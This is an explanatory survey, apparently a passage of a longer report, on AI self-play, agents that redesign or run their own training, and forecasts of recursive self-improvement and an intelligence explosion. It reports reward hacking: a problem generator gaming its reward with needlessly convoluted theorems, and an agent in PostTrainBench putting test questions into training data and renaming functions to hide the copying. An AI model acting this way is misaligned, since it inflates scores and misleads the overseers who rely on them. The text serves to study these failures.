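A generator rewarded only on the basis of the solver's success rate gradually learns to write needlessly complicated problems. In experiments, it produced theorems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually, over 80% of the generated problems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original ones, and the generated problems' conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Adding clauses is probably an easy way to adjust a problem's difficulty without requiring any new mathematics. The solver had more problems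 to practise on than before but learned less that was useful. This is reward hacking by the generator, and even a perfect proof checker cannot prevent it, because the proofs are valid.

The remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, has two parts. The generator receives an unsolved problem and has to write a simpler one that would help with it. A third copy of the model, the Guide, then scores the result. It rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 0 or 1. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero. Otherwise it is:

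relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), or 0 if this is negative

A clear problem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A highly relevant problem with a tangled conclusion scores 0. The generator's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty reward, which is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The difficulty reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

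All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained extensively on Lean. In each round, the solver attempted every original and new problem eight times. It then trained on its correct proofs, but only for problems it had solved in at most half of its attempts.

Bailey and colleagues counted how many of the original problems the solver had proved at least once, and fitted the same kind of curve that Khatri and colleagues used for ScaleRL. They also tested versions with parts removed:

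| Version | Generated problems | Result on the original problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Similar in length and form to the originals | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Increasingly long and complicated | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Generator without training | The solver soon mastered them | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than the two above |
| No unsolved problems to work from, and no Guide | Difficult but unrelated to the originals | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

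So the largest benefit came from aiming the new problems at unsolved ones. It is less certain that the Guide raised the ceiling, because the fitted value rose by 1.6 percentage points and refitting the curve to random halves of the data typically moved it by 1.1. But the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, which is better evidence that the Guide helps.

The full method passed the fitted ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training had never solved. This comparison slightly favors the full method, because the self-play run made about twice as many attempts, and a second run of ordinary training would probably have solved a few of those problems by luck.

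After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, could solve in four attempts each (pass@4). The smaller model's total includes every problem it solved at any time during training, when it made about 1,600 attempts at each. The larger model might have solved many more with that many attempts. The result shows that a small model can solve many of the problems in a particular set with enough computation, but not that it became better at mathematics than the larger model.

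The new method's curve is still estimated to level off at 67.1%, which would leave about a third of the problems unsolved however long training continued. Some of these may be impossible, since a program translated them into Lean and may have introduced errors that the filters missed. The estimate also applies only to this training setup, in which the Guide stayed fixed. Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide would have to learn as well before the method could solve the hardest problems, because what counts as a helpful stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

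The solver can also cause the generator to fail. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, the loss function that did well in ScaleRL, the solver's entropy collapsed. For nearly every problem, it then succeeded on either all of its attempts or none, so the generator received no reward and stopped learning. Self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when a task generator could keep finding useful theorems indefinitely. They treat all theorems as points in a graph, where a line connects two theorems if each prover under consideration is about as likely to prove one as the other. The generator moves from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems the generator finds.

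How fast this works depends on how well connected the graph is. For any finite set of theorems A, let deg(A) be the number of connections its members have in total, counting a connection twice if both ends are in A, and let |∂A| be the number of connections that leave the set. For the simplest kind of exploration, the condition is:

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

The constant κ has to be the same for every set. If κ = 3, at least a third of the connections counted always lead somewhere new.

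Suppose the theorems form a single line, each with two neighbours. A block of 1,000 known theorems has only two connections leading out of it, and so does any longer block, so the share of connections that lead outward has no minimum above zero. If exploration adds all the neighbours of known theorems in each round, it grows from one theorem to 21 in ten rounds. If the graph instead branches like a tree, with three neighbours for each theorem, at least a third of the connections always lead outward, and the same procedure reaches 3,070 theorems in ten rounds.

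Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially if the condition and some assumptions about training hold. The prover must generalise from a sample of theorems to similar ones, the generator must be able to find neighbouring theorems efficiently, and there must be infinitely many theorems. It is unknown whether real mathematics and real language models satisfy these conditions.

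Even exponential growth in this sense might have little value, since a prover could learn a huge number of arithmetic facts and nothing else. Chen and Li therefore propose counting all the theorems within a few steps of a known one. Suppose two provers each know six theorems, one with all six in a single cluster and the other with them spread over two. The second prover has more new theorems within reach. Chen and Li describe a generator that chooses neighbours to increase this kind of diversity, a mathematical version of what R-Diverse attempts by comparing programs.

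### What a closed system needs

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) considers an agent that learns entirely from language it produces itself. He argues that such an agent could in principle master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches what an outside observer wants, its experience covers a broad enough range of situations, and it has enough computing power and model capacity.

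In R-Zero, feedback worsens because the majority answers become less accurate, and coverage is limited because the questions repeat. Absolute Zero has excellent feedback but covers only programs that give the same output every time. Scale seems to help but not to be enough, since R-Zero's larger models also declined, though later than the smaller ones.

Schaul regards feedback and coverage as the difficult conditions, since developers can keep adding computing power. He suggests having agents play many different language games, each with its own rules and scoring. Feedback would then be easier, because a narrow game can have a clear score. But something still has to decide which games are worth playing. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, people did much of this. They chose the target problems, and they wrote the Guide's instructions after reading generated problems and noting their flaws.

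### Tasks from outside text and software

Another way to improve coverage is to add information from outside the system. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the task generator reads a document from a large collection and writes a question and answer based on it. The solver has to answer without seeing the document, so the generator can have an answer that the solver lacks, even if both are the same model. New documents also bring in new subjects and facts.

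Feedback based on the document is more reliable than a vote but less reliable than feedback from Python or Lean, because the generator might misread the document or the document might be wrong.

Real software offers a stricter check. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has an agent insert bugs into existing software projects and provide tests that expose them. The agent then tries to repair the bugs, and the tests determine whether it succeeded. The projects contain thousands of connected parts that the model did not invent, so the tasks resemble real programming more closely than Absolute Zero's short functions. Each bug also has a solution, because restoring the original code would fix it. But tests can miss faults, and an agent that writes both the bugs and the tests could still drift towards unrealistic bugs.

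Both methods rely on work that people have already done. In *SPICE*, someone has usually written down the answer, and in the software tasks, someone has built a working version. An agent could still become superhuman this way by being faster and more reliable than any expert or by combining knowledge from many fields. To train directly on problems nobody has solved, it needs a check that works without a known answer, such as a proof checker or an experiment.

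## Does the answer change if the agent can redesign its own training?

In every system described so far, people chose the training method. R-Zero's models wrote their own questions, for instance, but Huang and colleagues decided how to score them and how long each round lasted. Repeating a training step means applying the same F again and again. An agent that redesigns its training also changes F between steps:

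θₙ₊₁ = Fₙ(θₙ)

Fₙ₊₁ = the best training method that the agent with weights θₙ₊₁ can find

The performance ceiling of one training method would not necessarily limit an agent that can redesign its own training. People raised the ceiling of Khatri and colleagues' basic recipe by changing its parts, and an agent that could find such changes itself might switch to a new recipe whenever gains from the old one leveled off.

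Finding better training methods can be slow, though, because testing one usually means training a model with it, which can take weeks. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Continued progress therefore depends on the agent getting better at research faster than the research gets harder.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent can most easily redesign the ordinary program that gives its language model tools and stores its notes. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that writes a changed version of its own code, then tests the new version on programming tasks. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would instead need a proof that the change helps.

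The system keeps an archive of the agents it has produced. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system grows a branching tree from this archive, so it can explore several lines of development at once. This helps it avoid dead ends, because a change with no immediate benefit may still lead to a useful one. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by all its descendants.

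The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't change the language model's weights. It may find better tools or a better way of organising the work, but its performance is limited to what that model can do with the best possible program around it. To raise that limit, the agent would have to train a better model.

### Agents that train other models

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested whether agents can do post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a base model with up to 4 billion parameters, a benchmark to aim for, internet access and ten hours on one graphics chip. It had to find or write the training data, choose a method and hand in a trained model. These are the average scores over four base models and seven benchmarks:

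| Models tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 |
| Models trained by the best agent | 23.2 |
| Official versions from the models' developers | 51.1 |

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tripled the base models' score. But showing the base models a few examples, with no further training, achieved about two thirds of that gain. Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail because they write answers in the wrong format, a problem that simple training can fix.

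More time helped some agents more than others. The trained models scored about 10 to 12 after one hour. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, scores levelled off after about five hours, while with GPT-5.1 Codex Max they were still rising at ten. Some agents wrote as many as ten versions of their training script, but they mostly adjusted the data and settings. The agents chose among known training methods rather than inventing new ones. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning (GRPO).

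The agents could beat the official models on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's official version. But Google had to train its model for many uses, while the agent could train only for the test.

Newer agents seem much better at this. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5 to 36.5. The official version scored 44.8, so the agent closed 79% of the gap. The best agent in Rank and colleagues' study closed 36%, though that figure averages over four base models.

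Some agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for this 12 times in 84 runs, mostly for putting test questions or close copies of them into the training data. In one case, it renamed functions in a way that disguised the copying. This is reward hacking applied to the training method. If agents trained their own successors and nobody checked, scores could keep rising from one generation to the next without any real improvement.

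### Did the gains continue?

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, ran a longer experiment at Amazon with a 30-billion-parameter model. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried out different changes to the training data or method. Another agent then compared the results and wrote the plan for the next round. The goal was to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles:

| Round | Score on the system's own test | Score on the public leaderboard |
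|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. The gains continued through all four rounds but fell from 0.02 to 0.01 per round.

In round 3, the agents found ways to raise the internal score sharply, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The planning agent then told the others to stop chasing the internal score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a genuine discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had already written a rule that the leaderboard took priority and that a gap between the two scores was a warning sign. Without the leaderboard, the agents could not have noticed the problem.

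Every round also started from the same base model and a setup that people had checked. An earlier version, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, failed because uncontrolled differences accumulated. The system therefore gained knowledge about how to train this model, but the agents doing the research didn't become more capable, so this wasn't recursive self-improvement.

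*Agent-World* (2026) shows a similar slowdown when a system redesigns the practice environments instead of the training method. A diagnosis agent studies where a model fails, and the model then trains in new environments aimed at those weaknesses. On one test of tool use, a 14-billion-parameter model improved by 6.8 points in the first round and 1.8 in the second. Two rounds, or even four, are too few to tell a temporary slowdown from a ceiling.

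Researchers are starting to connect the parts of the loop. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks, record agents working on them and train a model on the records, so that the model practises training models. People often keep control of the expensive decisions, however. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), an agent diagnoses problems and proposes changes, but a person has to approve every training run.

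### When would progress accelerate?

Forecasters often summarise the returns to AI research with a single number, r. When the total research ever done doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Each doubling of software efficiency halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that twice the efficiency allows twice as much research on the same chips. If r = 0.5, doubling efficiency requires four times as much cumulative research, but the new efficiency only doubles the speed of research. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before. If r = 2, doubling efficiency requires only 1.41 times as much cumulative research, so each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last. In general:

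time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| All ten together | 1,023 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

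Progress at fixed compute therefore accelerates only if r is above 1. With r = 0.5, efficiency still has no ceiling, but its growth soon becomes too slow to matter. With r = 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is physically impossible, so r would have to fall eventually. Full automation of AI research isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, because r could be below 1 even with no humans involved.

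### Cunningham and colleagues' estimate

Today's AI systems only assist with research, so the condition needs another term for how much they help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In simplified form, their condition is:

loop strength = r × u × 6.5 > 1

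Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 comes from past models and means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, the loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. They estimate the actual increase per point by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier model came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with Claude. This works out to about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

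Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough, and small changes to it can reverse the conclusion. Estimates of efficiency growth range up to tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 and the loop strength to about 1.2 if research inputs still tripled. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speedup is very likely an overestimate. If the true speedup was twofold and r = 1, the loop strength was only about 0.28. The benefit of each additional point also seems to be increasing, so an average over the past could understate the current strength.

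A loop strength above 1 might not last, either. If AI mainly improves one part of the process, progress could speed up briefly and then stall. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broader ones that most work requires. The narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones do not, so an agent might become superhuman at AI research long before it became generally superhuman. A loop with a fixed supply of chips could also stall, because some improvements only help in larger training runs.

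### Evidence from the laboratories

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam pointed out that the post's chart showed no tasks that Claude completed fully autonomously.

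Other measures come from staff surveys and counts of code, which are hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because a small staff survey provided little evidence. Anthropic later said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. An entry in METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive. Even this favourable estimate of the productivity gain is much smaller than the increase in code.

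METR's most detailed assessment appeared on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's main estimate, that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

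After accounting for other sources of error, METR estimated the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up.

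Staff also estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula with r = 1, a loop strength of 1 requires almost exactly that increase over 16 points. But the new model is probably more than 16 points ahead of the 2025 model, so the required increase would be larger. METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company.

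A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's compute was still growing, while the condition on r concerns what would happen if that growth stopped. If AI doubled research effort once, progress would speed up for a while even if r were well below 1. A stronger test would be whether the pace keeps rising as each new model is used in the research.

The evidence on what agents can do alone is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but METR also found that AI contributes to Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. It did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

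### Would a shortage of data stop the loop?

Training requires data as well as computing power, so a loop might run out of useful data first. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it. Today's models would need a huge number of examples to learn every job in the economy. But the essay predicts that AI will first become superhuman at AI research, where experiments are software that can run inside a data centre. Such an AI could then design a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does, and collecting those examples might take only a few months.

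A learning algorithm developed on computer tasks might fail in the real world. Forethought replies that learning algorithms generalise well, as AlphaZero's did across chess and Go, even though trained networks generalise badly.

This example is less reassuring than it seems, because much other work lacks the exact rules and certain results of board games, and gains on checkable tasks may not carry over to it. Even on logic puzzles, Shi and colleagues' agents lost track of real progress by round 3, and only an outside score corrected them. Forethought does expect AI to have some real-world tasks to check itself against, but some feedback takes time that no algorithm can save. For example, even a perfect learner has to wait for the result of a medical trial that must follow patients for two years.

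Forethought accepts that two other problems would slow the loop. First, developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and human-written software. Above human level, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. The second problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", is that models learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If an AI invented a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, no such material would exist for it. The AI might then be worse at using its own invention than at using the old method.

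The essay argues that neither problem prevents acceleration, because each makes every later stage harder by about the same amount. In the example with r = 2, the first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so progress still accelerates. But this depends on the added difficulty staying constant. If it compounded instead, so that the second doubling took 50% longer and the third 125% longer, the doublings would take 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect the added difficulty to stay roughly constant, but nobody has measured it above human level.

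Forethought also thinks a shortage of compute, rather than data, could very plausibly stop the loop. Algorithms may have improved in the past partly because training runs kept growing. If progress would be half as fast with fixed training compute, the estimate of r should also be halved, for instance from 1.5 to 0.75.

### Diminishing returns and the replies

Naam expects very rapid progress but no runaway explosion. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The choice of productivity figure could account for much of the difference. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With 1.4 in place of Anthropic's figure of 4, Cunningham and colleagues' formula implies that the loop would have to be about 7 times stronger.

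Naam's main evidence comes from OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks of about three hours. Real research seems far harder for these models than benchmark tasks of the same length. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. The flat trend is also ambiguous, since researchers may give better models harder work of the same length.

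Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He thinks AI can already optimise a single score, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. He therefore doubts that results on PostTrainBench will remain informative for long. In his view, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also expects people to remain a bottleneck, because companies won't hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to unsupervised agents.

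Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, because similar agents have similar ideas and people still have to direct them. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share s of the work can't be sped up and the rest becomes k times faster, the overall speedup is:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s = 0.2, making the rest 10 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 3.6, and making it 100 times faster raises the speedup to only 4.8. Adding more agents cannot raise it above 5.

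METR's November findings are the most direct reply to both writers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no strong diminishing returns, even though its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He argues that sceptics saw a steady trend because they looked only at public models, while the faster progress is in unreleased ones. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing has sped up, but a weaker one to Naam and Lambert, who both expect AI to speed up research for a while. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, the part most relevant to the two writers' argument.

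Amdahl's law doesn't settle the matter either, because s can change. If better agents reduced the share of work that only people can do from 20% to 5%, the limit would rise from 5 to 20. Lambert expects people to keep choosing which experiments to run, but some evidence suggests that AI is improving at this task. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However, these were single decisions, and a research programme requires long chains of them whose results may take months to arrive.

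## Does biological evolution show that a blind training loop can reach high intelligence?

No self-training experiment has run long enough to settle these disputes, so people often turn to a process that has run for billions of years. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the next generation inherits more of the successful traits. Nothing in this cycle plans ahead, yet it produced people. The argument from evolution to self-training goes:

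1. Variation and selection, without foresight, produced human intelligence.
2. So a simple process of repeated improvement can produce human-level intelligence.
3. Repeated training of a language-model agent is also a simple process of repeated improvement.
4. So repeated training might produce human-level intelligence too.

Step 1 is evidence, and very few scientists dispute it. Step 2 follows, but only in the sense that a blind process has produced high intelligence at least once. How likely that was and what resources it required remain open. Step 3 is an analogy, so the conclusion is only as strong as the resemblance between evolution and the training loop. Also, as far as anyone knows, evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than people, so it offers no example of a process that went past human ability.

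*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two stronger versions of the argument from evolution. In one, evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything, so the problem can't be extremely hard for engineers, who can use any method they like. In the other, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Both assume that human intelligence was reasonably easy to evolve.

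### The selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom object that our own existence may be poor evidence for this assumption. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take extraordinary luck and evolve on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every civilisation that asks the question will find that evolution produced it, so we can infer little about the odds from our own case.

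How serious this is depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from a group of observers, such as all evolved civilisations. Everyone in that group evolved, whether intelligence is common or rare, so the fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis.

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours, so the odds that it does rise by the same factor, which would overwhelm practically any evidence from biology. But the same assumption would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, even if we had only the slightest suspicion of it beforehand. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to look at the evolutionary record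 instead.

### What the evolutionary record adds

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, but not that other animals acquired similar abilities. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages develop the same trait, is therefore better evidence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. If we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

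Octopuses use tools, remember and communicate visually. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, are arguably comparable to great apes. Evolution therefore produced complex learning several times from a simple start. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three explanations that this leaves open:

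- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once nervous systems exist.
- There is a very hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and that of a human.
- The shared ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to build on, and that was the lucky part.

The second explanation is hard to rule out from the evolutionary record because human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. This may be weak evidence, though, since the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, and no other hominin survives.

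Timing provides another clue. Call a step hard if it would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. If evolution has to complete n such steps in order, the chance of finishing them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so civilisations that need many hard steps should mostly appear near the end of the habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. The share of successful planets that succeed as early as ours is then about:

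(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

This probability is about a fifth for seven hard steps, 1% for 20, and less than one in a billion for 100, so the model counts strongly against a long series of hard steps. It also suggests that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could still be almost impossibly hard. The physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligence does not evolve very easily, because if it normally appeared quickly, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier.

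Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument should still make human-level AI seem more feasible, though less so than its supporters assumed. For language models, when a hard step occurred in evolution matters as much as how hard it was. If the origin of life was a lucky accident, that would hardly concern AI developers. A hard step between apes and humans would matter more, but a language model starts from text that humans wrote, so it doesn't have to take that step unaided.

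### How much would it cost to repeat?

Even if intelligence was easy to evolve, repeating the search might take far too much computation. The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and considered six ways, which she called anchors, of relating its biology to the computation needed for training. The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

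Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. This gives 10²⁵ operations per second in total, or 10⁴ per animal, for about a billion years:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

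A million chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about three trillion years to do this.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to account for other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. (Their inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶.

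Cotra's figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate a realistic environment, which evolution already had. Sempere argues that including it could make the total much higher. A commenter on Sempere's post replies that the animals might not need a complicated physical world and could instead play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Training agents on real software avoids some of this computation, because nobody has to simulate the software.

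The estimate also leaves out luck. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in a trillion, repeating Earth's search once, with 10⁴¹ operations, would almost certainly fail. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the computation needed to evolve intelligence only if Earth was not unusually lucky. Disagreements about the figure itself are minor by comparison. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses a thermodynamic estimate to suggest an upper limit of 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ operations, less than a factor of six below 10⁴¹.

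But most of that computation did nothing to increase intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal and gets stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon, and that much of selection's power goes into contests between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence also uses energy and delays maturity, so selection often works against it. They say that avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ operations. One of the chips in the example could do the last of these in about ten seconds, so the range is too wide to be of much use for prediction.

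The evolution anchor also covers only one way of finding intelligence. Another of Cotra's anchors counts the computation one human brain performs as it grows up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 30 years of experience amount to about 10²⁴ operations, 17 orders of magnitude fewer than evolution used. This figure leaves out the computation evolution used to design the brain a child starts with. But the gap between the two anchors shows how much the computation required depends on the learning method and its starting point. Cotra treated the evolution anchor as an upper limit for this reason, and a developer who finds a better method than blind search could need far less computation.

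### Comparing the two processes

The analogy in step 3 is stronger for some parts of the process than for others:

| Part | Biological evolution | Repeated training with a fixed method | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, which shape the brain and how it learns | The model's attempts, and then its weights | Evolution |
| What succeeds | Anything that leaves more descendants | Attempts that score well on chosen tasks | Training, if the score measures the right thing |
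| How credit is assigned | Whole organisms reproduce or fail to | A gradient gives a direction for every weight | Training |
| How many versions exist | Many lineages at once | Usually one current set of weights | Evolution for variety, training for cost |
| Starting point | Simple animals | A model trained on human text | Training, at least up to human level |
| Environment | The physical world, full of competitors | A fixed set of tasks | Evolution |

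Credit assignment is probably training's largest advantage over evolution. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and selection then acts on the whole organism, so a good gene can disappear along with a bad one. Sexual reproduction reduces this problem by separating genes inherited together. Policy-gradient training also starts from random attempts, but it then calculates which direction to adjust every weight. For a small change to a billion weights, a step in a random direction typically has about 1/30,000 of the effect of an equal step in the best direction, and half the time it makes performance worse. Gradient estimates are noisy, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

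Developers also choose a target for training. Natural selection does not target intelligence, and most organisms do well without much of it. A score for solving mathematics problems rewards reasoning much more directly. But an agent can find ways to raise its score without doing the intended task. Evolution has no equivalent problem, because any trick that leaves an organism with more descendants counts as success.

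Evolution has advantages over ordinary training in how long it can keep finding something new. Genes determine how a brain grows and learns, so evolution changed the learning method as well as what organisms did with it. Ordinary training changes only the weights and keeps F fixed. Evolution is therefore more like an agent that redesigns its own training. A population can also preserve abilities that one lineage loses, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps earlier agents available.

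The environment may matter even more. When predators get faster, their prey face a harder problem, and rivals within a species improve together, so the tasks animals face keep changing. Self-play imitates this, but language models that write their own tasks have tended to repeat themselves or make the tasks needlessly complex. Competition in nature can also continue without raising intelligence, as it does between parasites and immune systems.

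Pretraining helps self-training most at the beginning. It gives a language model access to ideas that took people thousands of years to develop, so self-training doesn't have to start from an intelligence as simple as a worm's. Evolution's success is less relevant to whether a model can reach human level, because the model gets much of the way there by learning from humans.

### Why did human ability rise so quickly?

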